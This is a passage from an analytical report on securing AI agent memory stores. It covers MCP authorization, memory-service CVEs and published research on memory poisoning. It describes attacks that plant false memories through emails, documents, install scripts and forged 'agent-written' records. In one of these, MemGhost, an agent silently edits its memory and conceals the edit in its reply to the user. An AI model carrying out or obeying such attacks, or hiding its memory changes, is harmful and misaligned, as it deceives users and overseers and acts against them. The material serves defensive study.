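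2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server and opens a login page in the user's browser. Its request names the memory server as the place where it wants to use the token.
3. The user approves. The authorization server sends a code back through the browser, and the client exchanges the code for a token. It also has to prove that it was the program that started the login, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
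4. The client sends the token with every request. The memory server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this memory server and no other.
5. The memory server checks the token's scopes, which are labels for the permitted operations. If they don't cover the request, it returns a 403 error, and the client can ask the user for more.

A memory service can define its own scopes, so it could offer one for adding memories without reading them. The standard recommends that clients request only the scopes they need, but this has little effect if the service has a single scope for everything.

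Authorization is optional in MCP, so a memory service can comply with the standard and still accept anonymous requests. Servers that support authorization over HTTP are advised, but not required, to follow the standard's detailed rules. Under these rules, a client must send the token in a header and never in the web address, where it could easily end up in a log. Servers that use stdio should instead take their credentials from the environment.

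Most of these rules predate the July 2026 revision of MCP. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that the login procedure and the discovery of authorization servers were already in place, and that the revision mainly clarified how existing OAuth practice applies. One change is that clients using several authorization servers must now check which server a response came from, if the response names one, so that a malicious server can't trick them into sending it a code issued by another.

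The revision also clarifies how agents that work for hours can obtain refresh tokens, which let them get new access tokens without another login. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens, so that a stolen one soon stops working. Refresh tokens usually last longer, so they are more useful to an attacker. The authorization server has to regularly replace refresh tokens issued to programs that can't store a secret securely, such as most desktop applications.

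OAuth appeals to companies mainly because it can use the accounts their staff already have. An extension announced on the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) lets an organisation assign MCP servers centrally through its identity provider, so a new employee's agent gets access at first login. Presumably the same system can withdraw access when the employee leaves, though possibly not until any outstanding tokens expire.

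In TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, normally only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS, the client presents one too and proves that it holds the matching private key. Unlike with keys and tokens, the client doesn't send this secret, so someone who finds a recorded request in a log can't use it to impersonate the client. The Coalition for Secure AI lists mutual TLS among the controls for HTTP connections, as a protection against impersonation.

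Someone has to issue, renew and revoke certificates for every client, which is manageable for a dozen background workers but tedious for a whole company's laptops. Malware that copies a private key from a disk can also impersonate the key's owner. The coalition suggests combining SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs cryptographic identities, with tokens that a client can use only if it proves possession of a key. The team's office server could reasonably use OAuth for people and certificates for background workers.

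### Encryption in transit

Static keys and ordinary OAuth tokens work for anyone who holds them, so they need an encrypted connection. Without one, anyone who can observe traffic on the office network can read the memories in each reply, and can copy the key or token from a request and use it to make their own requests.

An attacker who can alter the traffic doesn't need the key. They can change a memory on its way from the store to the agent, so that the agent connects to the wrong database. The stored entry remains correct, so inspecting the store later won't reveal the change.

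TLS prevents both attacks if the client checks the server's certificate. Internal servers often have certificates that laptops don't recognise, and a developer tired of the warnings may turn the check off. The connection is still encrypted, but the server may be an impostor. Installing the organisation's own certificate authority on each machine is a better solution. If TLS ends at a reverse proxy in front of the memory service, traffic between the proxy and the service needs its own protection when it crosses a network.

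### A program with someone else's authority

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone misleads into using its authority on their behalf. Suppose the team adds a chat bot with write access to the store. An intern with only read access asks the bot to remember that the tests need a different database. The bot saves this with its own key, and every check passes even though the intern doesn't have write access.

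To catch this, the service needs to identify both the calling program and the person it is acting for. Redis lets an application send a user's access token together with its own agent key. The token identifies the person, which helps protect individual users' records. But the service still takes permissions for the store from the bot's key, so the bot itself has to check whether the intern may write to shared memories.

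Some developers use a shortcut called token passthrough, in which a server accepts whatever token the client sends and forwards it to the next service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* says this lets an attacker who compromises one service reuse its tokens at others, and makes logs unreliable because requests may appear to come from someone else. An attacker could then use a token for the team's calendar to access its memory store. MCP forbids the practice. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends token exchange instead, in which the server trades the incoming token for a new one and records who requested what.

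Model Context Protocol's maintainers describe a subtler version that could affect a memory server importing documents from an outside service. The memory server registers with that service once and uses the same client ID for all its users. When a user approves the connection, the outside service records the approval in a browser cookie. An attacker then registers their own client with the memory server and sends the user a link. If the user opens it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips its approval page, and the memory server sends an authorization code to the attacker, who can exchange it for a token and act as the user. The memory server can prevent this by asking the user to approve each new client before it contacts the outside service.

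If a service returns a session's memories to anyone who supplies the session number or a similar identifier, an attacker only has to guess or find one. The maintainers therefore require servers with authorization to check the caller on each request, and they recommend taking the user's identity from the verified token.

None of these checks would stop the hostile README.

### The routes without a check

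A well-designed authentication scheme can still leave part of a program unprotected. The flaw in document endpoints that OSV recorded, CVE-2026-50027, was in mcp-memory-service, the same program whose dashboard any website could read. It has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

The service's memory routes checked for credentials, but the developers put the document routes in a separate file and left the check out. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-50027* lists seven such unprotected routes. In the test that OSV describes, the memory routes refused a caller without a key. The same caller then uploaded a document and used a document route to remove everything with a certain tag, which deleted a memory that an authenticated user had saved. Reading was more limited, and the record doesn't show a way to fetch the entire store.

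The flaw affected exactly those operators who had turned authentication on. An operator who set a key and tried the obvious route without it would have been refused, and would reasonably have concluded that the key worked.

Version 10.67.1 adds the missing check to each route. SecureLayer7 advises anyone who can't upgrade to restrict the service to loopback or put it behind a reverse proxy that authenticates callers. The upgrade fixes the vulnerability, but developers still have to remember to protect each new route. A safer design authenticates every request before it reaches any route and lists the few exceptions, such as a health check. If a developer forgets to list an exception, the route refuses callers it should accept, and users will soon report the error. An automated test can also call every route without credentials and fail if any of them answers.

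The rule applies to ports as well. Milvus, a vector database, opened a metrics port by default, and OSV's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026) reports that callers could use the database's programming interface through that port without authenticating. Versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 fixed the flaw, which also scored 9.8. An operator who had protected the main port might not have thought to test the metrics port.

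Authorization also needs to cover every interface. A service that identifies every caller correctly still fails if one interface ignores the caller's permissions, as mcp-memory-service did with MCP tool calls from read-only clients.

A gateway in front of a service can authenticate requests to routes that the service's developers forgot to protect. But Redis warns that callers must not be able to bypass the gateway unless the service also checks credentials.

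### When a read runs code

The three operations at the start of this section depend on the storage software working as intended. In *From SQLi to RCE*, Porat (2026), of the security company Check Point, describes flaws in LangGraph that let a caller go from reading stored state to running commands on the server. LangGraph is an open-source framework for building agents and has over 50 million downloads a month.

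LangGraph saves an agent's progress at each step in what it calls checkpoints. These hold the state of a running task, so they aren't quite the same as a store of facts, but they also outlive a conversation and the framework loads them back later. An application can let users look through past checkpoints and filter them. The attack combined two flaws:

1. The component that stores checkpoints in SQLite, a small database, inserted the names of the filter fields directly into its database query. A caller could put database instructions in a field name and make the query return a checkpoint that had never been in the database.
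2. LangGraph then converted the checkpoint from its stored format into Python objects. The stored data could name a function for the program to call during this conversion, and LangGraph didn't restrict which one. A forged checkpoint could therefore run any command that the server's account could run.

The attacker doesn't need write permission. The whole attack looks to the application like a request to view history, so a service that gave the caller read-only access would still have been vulnerable. Requiring a login wouldn't necessarily have helped either, if ordinary users could set the filter.

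A deployment is vulnerable only if the team hosts LangGraph itself, uses the SQLite component or the Redis one (which had a similar query flaw), and lets users control the filter. Porat found that the managed service from LangGraph's maker, which uses a different database, wasn't vulnerable. In its summary for general readers, Check Point warns that one overlooked interface can give an attacker complete control of a company's AI infrastructure, which somewhat overstates the risk for most installations. Porat doesn't report any attacks.

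LangGraph's developers fixed the SQLite query in December 2025, about three weeks after the report, which broke the chain. They fixed the Redis query in February 2026 and the conversion flaw in March. Before the March fix, anyone who could write to the checkpoint database some other way could presumably still have exploited the conversion flaw. Porat recommends at least version 3.0.1 of the SQLite component, 1.0.2 of the Redis component and 1.0.10 of LangGraph itself.

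A memory service can avoid the first flaw by passing everything from the caller to the database as data, including field names, or by accepting field names only from a fixed list. It can avoid the second by storing memories as plain text or simple structured data and never letting stored data choose what code to run.

ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026) reports a finding by the security firm HiddenLayer that callers without credentials could run code on vulnerable, internet-exposed servers running the ChromaDB vector database. An operator who leaves such a database open because its contents seem harmless still risks letting attackers run code on the server.

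### Counts of exposed servers

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) reports 12,520 MCP services reachable over the internet at 8,758 addresses on 28 April. By 6 May, the number of servers in its data had passed 21,000. Censys had started collecting only on 24 April, so much of that growth probably came from its scanner finding servers that were already online. Censys says many deployments operate without authentication, but its totals also include services that require a login.

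An earlier and smaller search, Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen*, looked more closely at access. It identified 1,862 MCP servers, and Goldberg checked 119 of them by hand. All 119 showed their list of tools to an anonymous caller. A server may do this and still require credentials to use the tools, so the result doesn't establish that a stranger could have read or changed data on all 119.

UpGuard, a security firm, surveyed 406 instances of the vector database Chroma that anyone could open without authentication. Most were in rudimentary use, but one contained up to 4,000 collections of data. In *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026), LeakIX mentions uranium mining documents that anyone could search, and blames organisations that feed documents into AI systems without considering where the resulting data is stored.

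None of these figures is a count of agent memory stores. MCP servers do many other jobs, and a vector database may contain product manuals rather than anything an agent wrote. The scans also miss servers reachable only from inside an office or laboratory network, as the team's service and the laboratory's would be.

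## How untrusted content gets written into memory

A firewall would hide the team's server from scans like these, and a caller who got past it would still need a valid token. Neither stops the hostile README's sentence from being stored, because the request to store it comes from a genuine client with a valid token. Authentication has worked properly here, but it identifies only the program making the request, not the author of the content.

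Removing the agent's write permission would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from saving anything useful. A log of writes doesn't help much, because it records the agent as the author.

### Four ways to write a memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, study how an outsider can get an agent to save something. Their attacker is fairly weak. They can't open the store, pose as the user or watch the agent work, and they don't know which model it uses. All they can do is put text where the agent will read it. That text can become a memory through four channels:

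1. The agent finds an instruction to save something and follows it. The instruction determines what the memory says.
2. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, tells the agent to save relevant or important information. The agent judges what it reads against that policy.
3. The session ends, or the conversation outgrows the model's context window, and the agent condenses it into memory. Developers call this compaction.
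4. The agent finishes a task and turns what it did into a skill, a set of steps to follow when a similar task comes up.

The coding assistant's memory about the staging database came through the third channel, because the service extracted it when the session ended. The README didn't need an instruction to remember the address.

An attacker using the first channel needs the model to obey a command, but one using the others only has to supply something that looks worth keeping, and the model writes the memory in its own words. Dash and colleagues consider skills a particularly valuable target because a skill directly controls what the agent does, while a stored fact only informs its reasoning.

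### Nine weaknesses behind the channels

Dash and colleagues trace the problem to nine weaknesses, two of them in the model. The model can't reliably distinguish instructions from data, and it loses track of the source of each piece of text when a prompt combines several sources.

The prompts that developers write can also let untrusted content into memory in two ways. A policy of saving "relevant" information sets no firm limit on what gets saved, and compaction prompts usually don't include an instruction to treat a stranger's document differently from the user's messages.

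The other five are in the software around the model. User messages, web pages, tool results and earlier memories all share one context window. Nothing checks a memory between the model's decision to save it and the write, and nothing checks a new skill either. An outsider can influence when compaction happens, because a long enough document will fill the context window while the malicious text is still in it. Some agents revise their skills after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as sound, so later versions build on a poisoned step.

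The list overlaps a little because the two missing checks are much the same fault in different places. It still helps the team decide what to fix, since they can't do much about the model's weaknesses but could rewrite a vague saving policy in an afternoon.

### Six attacks on two agents

Dash and colleagues also describe six attacks and measure them with a benchmark called MPBench. Each test gives an agent an ordinary task with one malicious text in the material it has to process. After the session, a language model judges whether the memory store now contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. A second session tests whether the agent acts on the entry.

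The benchmark contains 3,240 attacks across seven kinds of task, including file operations, email and web browsing. Dash and colleagues tested two open-source personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B with default settings. The table shows how often each attack got its content into memory.

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An instruction to remember something | 18.3% | 42.7% |
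| Conditional command | An instruction that takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as "yes" | 67.9% | 76.0% |
| Repetition before compaction | The same claim several times, often reworded, so that it seems important enough to keep | 45.1% | 85.2% |
| Plausible fact | A false policy or preference, with no instruction to save it | 8.3% | 64.5% |
| False precedent | A record of a task that supposedly succeeded, with a malicious step in it | 31.7% | 73.3% |
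| Poisoned skill | A task with a malicious step that the agent turns into a skill | Doesn't create skills this way | 58.3% |

On average, the attacks succeeded 34.3% of the time on OpenClaw and 66.7% on Hermes. Both agents used the same model, so the difference presumably comes from the software around it. Dash and colleagues attribute it to Hermes' more permissive saving policy and its compaction threshold of only 2,200 characters. Their explanation is plausible, but they compared two complete agents and didn't vary one setting at a time.

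Hermes saved the explicit command to memory least often of the six attacks. It saved even a false fact with no instruction attached more often, and filters that look for commands could miss such facts. OpenClaw rarely saved the false facts, so a cautious policy seems to help against them.

These results cover one model, and others may be easier or harder to fool. In the email, Slack and web browsing tests, the benchmark put the malicious text straight into the prompt instead of having the agent fetch it. The text appeared in a labelled block, and the benchmark told the agent to treat it as untrusted external data. A real agent would have to open the email first, but it might not get such a clear warning, so these tests could overstate or understate the danger. Dash and colleagues also excluded stores that several users share.

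*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tested five memory systems on 155 multi-session tasks. All five were susceptible to poisoning, and its effects again varied widely. The problem is therefore probably not limited to OpenClaw and Hermes.

### One email to a personal agent

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a working mail server and makes the agent find the malicious message among harmless ones, whereas MPBench's email tests don't include a mailbox. The paper's attack, MemGhost, needs only one email. The attacker gets no feedback, can't try again, and doesn't know the victim's model or settings.

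The attack starts when the agent checks the inbox, either at the user's request or on a schedule. The email leads the agent to edit its own memory files, and the agent then reports on the inbox without mentioning the edit. In a later session, it relies on the false memory.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model against a simulated agent to write these emails. They rewarded the model for getting the agent to save a false memory, especially in a file that loads in every session, and for keeping any sign of this out of the agent's reply.

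Zhang and colleagues counted an attempt as a complete success only if the agent saved the memory, kept quiet about it and later acted on it. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, attempts met this standard in 87.5% of 56 test cases during scheduled checks and 75% when the user asked for the check. The figures were 71.4% and 48.2% for an agent they built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and Sonnet 4.6. Five simpler, handwritten kinds of injection never got a memory saved on either setup.

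Saving the false memory was the easier part of the attack, and GPT-5.4 did so in 96.4% of scheduled checks. Replacing the memory files with Mem0, which uses a vector database, made little difference, as 85.7% of scheduled attacks on OpenClaw still succeeded completely.

The rates for complete success are probably somewhat too high. Zhang and colleagues began with 200 false memories, inserted each one directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that changed its behaviour. The benchmark therefore leaves out memories that this agent would have stored but ignored. Each run also started from a clean workspace, without months of genuine memories, and they assumed the email had already got past any spam filter.

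MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory in 98.2% of user-requested checks, but the attack stayed hidden in only 21.4%, because the model tended to include its reasoning in its reply. Zhang and colleagues got a similar effect by having the user ask the agent what it had checked and done. GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw still saved the memory in 67.9% of cases, but complete successes fell to 1.8%. With Sonnet 4.5, 19.6% of attacks still succeeded. Asking takes little effort and is worth doing, but the user then has to notice the strange entry and delete it. It helps much less with scheduled checks, where the user may never see a reply.

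Zhang and colleagues say that before publication they will report the attack to model providers and to the developers of OpenClaw and NanoClaw, another agent they tested. Their paper doesn't include a response from any of these developers or providers.

### A package that rewrites memory files

MemoryTrap, the attack on Claude Code, uses a script to write to memory, so it doesn't depend on the model deciding that something is worth saving. Once the developer has approved a malicious package, the package manager, npm, lets the package run the script during installation. Cisco's script overwrites the memory file of every project on the machine and changes a global setting so that the attacker's text enters the prompt with each message. If the developer has turned off automatic memory, the script sets it to turn back on at the next launch.

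None of Dash and colleagues' four channels covers this, because the script writes to the files directly. It is the same attack as the compromised package on the developer's laptop, except that the agent suggests and runs the installation.

The version that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into the system prompt, so the model treated them as highly authoritative. Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a fixed phrase, and Claude complied each time. In a second demonstration, the poisoned agent advised storing an API key in a source file that the developer would commit to the repository, and gave no security warning. Cisco doesn't give a success rate.

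Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. This reduces their authority, but it doesn't stop an installation script from editing the files. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user, which extends to scripts running as that user, and that users are responsible for vetting their dependencies. OpenClaw takes much the same position.

In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler says MemoryTrap has been remediated, which is fair for the specific route Cisco reported. A Cisco researcher writing for OWASP calls the change the right fix for that route but asks how many other tools still rely on their memories without enough validation. Habler also warns that a poisoned memory might spread to other users and to subagents, which are agents that handle part of a task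 for another agent. This concern is reasonable, but Cisco's published demonstration covers only one user's projects and does not test the wider spread.

### Imitating the agent's own conclusions

A memory can also record that a task is already done. Suppose an agent must validate patient records before importing them into a clinical database. If its memory contains a claim that another system has already checked records from the same source, the agent may skip validation.

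Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, forge records in an agent's memory. They first add three entries claiming that validation took place. Over ten more rounds, they add entries that cite a growing number of earlier runs, so that the practice looks well established. They label every entry as verified and written by the agent. The agent then decides to skip validation based on what appear to be its own notes, although no entry tells it to.

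The patient record agent skipped validation in all 50 trials with each of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 52% of trials on a question-answering agent and 48% on a shopping agent. Those two agents could see relevant passages or product listings when they made decisions, which probably explains the lower rates. Karamchandani and colleagues tested only research agents in a simulated environment, not commercial products, and report no vendor response.

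These figures offer little evidence about how untrusted content gets into memory, because Karamchandani and colleagues assume that the attacker can already write to the store. They suggest that this access could come from a compromised plugin, an insider or a store shared with other users, and they cite MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user plants entries through queries alone. The clean comparison runs used an empty store, so the forged entries apparently had little genuine history to compete with.

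The false precedents in MPBench partly fill this gap. A document alone put an invented record of past work into memory in 31.7% of tests on OpenClaw and 73.3% on Hermes. An attacker who used this route might not need to forge the label, since the agent itself would have written the entry.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tests forged reasoning on three models and reports that the threat is greater on more capable ones. But the newer Sonnet 4.6 resisted MemGhost more often than Sonnet 4.5 did. The two results are compatible because developers can train a model to reject instructions in a stranger's email, but the model has much less reason to reject its own records.

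### When reading and writing happen days apart

MemGhost causes the agent to write to memory during the same run in which it reads the email. In Microsoft's hypothetical case of the shared document, the assistant reads the hidden instructions in one session and calls the tool that updates its memory days later, after an unrelated message. Microsoft calls this delayed tool invocation.

The delay can make the write look more legitimate, because a memory write just after a message from the user looks more like something the user wanted than one just after the assistant opens a stranger's document. Microsoft 365 Copilot checks explicit memory writes against the user's intent, and an attacker would presumably choose a trigger that makes this comparison harder.

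MPBench's conditional command uses the same idea over a much shorter gap. It triggers when the user says something like "yes", and on OpenClaw it succeeded nearly four times as often as the explicit command. The benchmark didn't test a gap of several days, and Microsoft gives no success rate for its scenario.

Microsoft also doesn't explain where the instructions stay in the meantime. They have to be stored in something the assistant loads again, perhaps the saved chat history or an earlier memory. To prevent the attack, a developer therefore needs to check the memory store and everything else the assistant reloads. An investigator may also need to search further back, because the log shows a memory changing after a harmless message, while the document that caused the change may appear several days earlier.

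### Use outside the laboratory

The best evidence that people plant content in assistants' memory in practice comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, one of them a security vendor, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

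These companies typically put a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request that asks for a summary of the page and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some companies also inserted whole passages of marketing copy. Free tools can add such buttons to a website, so this takes very little skill.

The request reaches the assistant as the user's own message, a case that Dash and colleagues exclude from their study. Arriving this way makes the attack harder to stop in one respect, because even an assistant that never follows instructions in documents could follow a request that the user appears to have typed.

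Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the recommendation. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied by platform and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour no longer worked on Copilot. All the prompts contained fairly obvious phrases about remembering or trusting the company. A search for links like these wouldn't find an email like MemGhost's.

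Dash and colleagues also mention incidents involving Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. They cite this same study of marketing prompts for Microsoft and work by security researchers for the other two. Karamchandani and colleagues cite SpAIware, a demonstration that indirect prompt injection could write to ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI took more than two months to fix that vulnerability. These cases show that widely used products were vulnerable, but not that criminals attacked anyone.

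In November, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) described memory poisoning as a technique researchers were warning about. In the article, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, explained how an attack would work but didn't identify a victim.

There is good evidence that companies try to influence assistants' memories, but much less that criminals poison them to steal data or cause damage. The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because someone whose agent has saved a false memory may have no reason to look for it.

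### Which deployments are most exposed

Exposure to this attack depends mainly on what the agent reads and who approves its memories, and much less on where the store is located. If the developer's agent also manages their email, checks it every hour and saves memories automatically, anyone who knows the developer's address can try to write to the store by sending an email, even if the store is a subprocess with no network port on an encrypted laptop.

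Suppose the team's server holds only deployment notes, agents can read but not write them, and a colleague must review every entry before it is saved. Far more machines can reach this store than the one on the laptop, so it has a greater need for authentication. But the author of a malicious document has to get past a reviewer who knows the project. The reviewer would probably reject a note saying that the user prefers to skip two-factor login, but might well approve an otherwise sensible sentence containing a wrong database address, unless they checked the address.

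If the server automatically saves memories from everyone's sessions, an attacker needs only one developer's agent to read a malicious file, and the resulting memory can reach the whole team.

An agent that only works on repositories is harder for an attacker to reach than one that reads email, because the attacker has to wait for the developer to open a particular project. Once the developer opens it, the agent may read hundreds of files that the developer never looks at.

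For an agent that reads email, the developer could turn off memory writes during scheduled inbox checks. MemGhost was most effective during these checks on most of the models tested, and unattended checks probably produce few memories worth saving.

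## How a poisoned memory is recalled and acted on

A false memory causes harm only if recall places it in a later prompt and the model then relies on it. The rates that Dash and colleagues report for OpenClaw and Hermes cover only the earlier step of getting the memory into the store.

### Ranking memories by similarity

Suppose the developer asks for a new test and the memory service uses a vector database. The service scores each stored memory by how close its embedding is to that of the request. It then puts the k highest-scoring memories in the prompt, where the service's developers have chosen k.

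The usual score is cosine similarity. If q is the embedding of the request and m is the embedding of a memory, then

similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom treats each list as an arrow in space and divides by the lengths of both arrows, so only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

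Here is an invented example with only three numbers per embedding. The request has the embedding (2, 1, 0), and k is 2.

| Memory | Embedding | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Planted: new tests should use the database at the attacker's address | (3, 2, 0) | 0.992 |
| Genuine: run tests with the project's own script | (3, 1, 0) | 0.990 |
| Genuine: integration tests need the staging database at its real address | (1, 1, 0) | 0.949 |
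| Genuine: deploy only from the main branch | (0, 1, 3) | 0.141 |

Before the attack, the prompt would have contained the test script and the real database address. The planted entry pushes the real address into third place, so the agent sees only the false one. The score measures whether a memory is about the same subject as the request, not whether it is true. With a larger k, both addresses would reach the prompt, and the model would have to choose between them.

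An attacker can word a memory so that it ranks highly when the agent searches its store. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) use a language model to reword a false memory so that its average similarity to a set of plausible user requests increases. A second check rejects any version that changes the meaning. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, use a similar method with topics from a public archive of company email. Neither method needs access to the victim's store. In Torres and colleagues' study, the agents recalled most of the planted memories even though the attacker used a different embedding model from theirs, so keeping the embedding model secret probably wouldn't help much.

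Long attack text can fail at recall because some services cut conversations into short chunks and embed each one separately. If the cut falls between a condition, such as "when the user mentions tax", and the instruction that follows it, recall may fetch one without the other.

### Files that load in every session

If the agent loads its memory file at the start of each session, it will always load a planted line unless the file is truncated. The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested had a 200-line limit, so a line planted below that point would have had no effect. An attacker who can edit the file would avoid the limit by writing at the top.

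The model often does not act on a false memory that is unrelated to the task. When Pulipaka and colleagues put one in the prompt during unrelated work, models acted on it in 6% to 17% of agent tasks and in at most 6% of ordinary conversations. Those rates are low for a single session, but a busy coding agent may run dozens of sessions a week, and the model could act on a false entry in an always-loaded file in any of them.

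### Three probabilities

The chance that one attack leads to harm in one later session is a product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(written) × P(recalled, given written) × P(acted on, given recalled)

A published success rate can be any of the three rates or their product. For example, the same attack can have a storage rate of 99% and a harm rate of 20%.

Repeated sessions need a little care. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the agent saves the false memory with probability 0.8. In each later session on a relevant subject, there is then a 0.2 chance that the agent both recalls the memory and acts on it. For one session, the chance of harm is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. For ten independent sessions, the chance that the agent acts on the memory at least once is

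0.8 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.71

The first 0.8 is the chance that the agent saves the memory, and the second is the chance of getting through one session unharmed. The agent saves the memory once or not at all, so the total cannot exceed 0.8, however many sessions follow. Treating 0.16 as an independent chance in each session would wrongly give about 0.83.

Real sessions are unlikely to be independent. A developer tends to phrase requests in similar ways, so a memory that ranks too low for one request may rank too low for all of them. In the extreme case, the memory works every time for one developer in five and never for the others, and the chance of harm stays at 0.16 after ten sessions. The rate can also rise over time, because an agent that has used the false database address once may save a note about it, leaving two entries that agree. The rate can fall too, for example if the service saves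 genuine entries that rank higher.

Deleting the memory limits the number of chances the agent has to act on it. If the developer removes it after three relevant sessions, the figure in the example is about 0.39 instead of 0.71. Expiry also limits the chances, to the relevant sessions that occur before the deadline. A 30-day limit therefore offers little protection to someone who writes tests every day, and even less if each recall restarts the 30 days. Neither deletion nor expiry reverses what the agent has already done.

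### Sleeper memory poisoning

Sleeper memory poisoning, an attack by Pulipaka and colleagues, makes an assistant save a fabricated memory about its user, such as a preference or a standing workflow. The attacker controls only a document that the user shares with the assistant. The document contains a reusable template that can carry almost any false memory.

The study measured the three stages separately. The storage test used 700 pairs, each with one document and one false memory. Of the false memories, 500 concerned conversation, such as brand preferences or political beliefs, and 200 concerned an agent's actions. The tests of the later stages placed false memories among genuine ones and began a new session without the document. A language model chose which memories to recall. The agent tasks ran in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw.

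The table shows results for memories about agent actions. The storage column covers assistants that save memories themselves, and the other two columns cover requests on a related subject.

| Model | Saved | Recalled, once saved | Acted on, once recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
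| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The baseline attack hid each false memory in an invented user review at the end of the document. The two GPT models saved these in at most 3% of cases and Sonnet saved none, but DeepSeek saved 59.5%, so a crude attack can be enough against some models.

Sonnet resists false memories almost entirely by not saving them, as the first column shows. It rarely saved false memories about agent actions, but once such a memory was in its prompt, Sonnet acted on it in 60% of relevant tasks. A memory that reached the store some other way, perhaps through an installation script like Cisco's, would therefore bypass most of Sonnet's resistance. Sonnet saved false memories about conversation more often, at 64.2%, and once recalled, they affected its replies in 69% of related conversations. This happened even though Claude's system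 prompt, as Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed it, warns that memories may be malicious.

Recall depended heavily on whether the request was related to the memory. For unrelated requests, the recall rate fell to 13–18% for memories about agent actions and 3–8% for memories about conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues think false memories work best when they look like useful context for the task, because the model can follow them and still appear to do what the user asked.

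The headline range of 60% to 89% comes from the last column of the table, so it applies only after the poisoned memory has been recalled. The conference abstract of *Hidden in Memory* describes it as a share of successful injections, which isn't quite what the experiment measured, because that share would also depend on how often the memory was recalled. In complete runs from document to action, the rate for related requests was between 3% and 66%, depending on the model.

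Multiplying the three rates for GPT-5.4 gives about 79%, well above the highest complete rate, probably because the later stages didn't use the memories the attack produced. Pulipaka and colleagues instead asked each model directly to save the false memory and used its wording, or another model's wording if it refused. This kept the number of tests equal across models, but the memories may have been clearer than those an attack would leave.

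Some of the successful attacks were also tried by hand on live products. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the memory in 24 of 25 cases. This is good evidence that real products can save such memories, but it isn't a general success rate, because the test used only attacks that had already worked. No results were reported on whether the live products later acted on the memories.

### Trojan Hippo Bench

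Das and colleagues built Trojan Hippo Bench around a simulated email assistant that can read, search, send, reply to and forward messages. The assistant reads one malicious email and then completes several ordinary sessions. Eventually the user mentions a sensitive topic (finance, health, legal affairs, tax or identity). The attack succeeds if the assistant emails the attacker what the user said.

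The attacker is stronger than in the sleeper study, since they know the assistant's system prompt, tools and type of memory. A program repeatedly rewrites the email and keeps the versions that work best in a training environment. Das and colleagues then test the best version on new cases. Each reported rate is an average over 60 runs.

The study compared four kinds of memory. The first cuts conversations into chunks and recalls the eight most similar. The second, Mem0, extracts facts and recalls ten. The third is a list that the assistant updates with a tool and loads in full at every turn. The fourth keeps the whole conversation history in the prompt and drops the oldest text when space runs out.

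The attack's success rate reached 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% with GPT-5-mini. After 100 ordinary sessions, the rate for GPT-5-mini was 85% with Mem0, 80% with chunks, 60% with the conversation history and 15% with the list. The attack never succeeded without memory, so its success depended on what the assistant had kept.

The list has the lowest success rate, although its recall is certain. Das and colleagues report only how often the whole attack succeeded, so we can't be sure which stage failed. It was most likely storage, because the assistant has to decide to call the tool that updates the list, while the other three kinds of memory save material automatically. The conversation history has the opposite weakness, since it should eventually lose the malicious email, but 100 sessions evidently weren't enough to remove every trace of it.

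With Gemini, the attack's success rate showed no clear decline across 100 sessions. The attack lay dormant during these sessions rather than getting a new chance to work in each one, so the result shows that the poisoned memory lasts but doesn't test the calculation for repeated sessions. Results varied a lot when Das and colleagues shuffled the order of the ordinary sessions, presumably because this changed what else was in memory.

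Das and colleagues then sent the emails written for GPT-5-mini to the larger GPT-5 without adapting them. The attack still succeeded in 70% of cases with chunks and 35% with the conversation history, but in only 5% with the list and none with Mem0. They expect that emails optimised for GPT-5 would do better, but didn't try this because of the cost.

### GhostWriter

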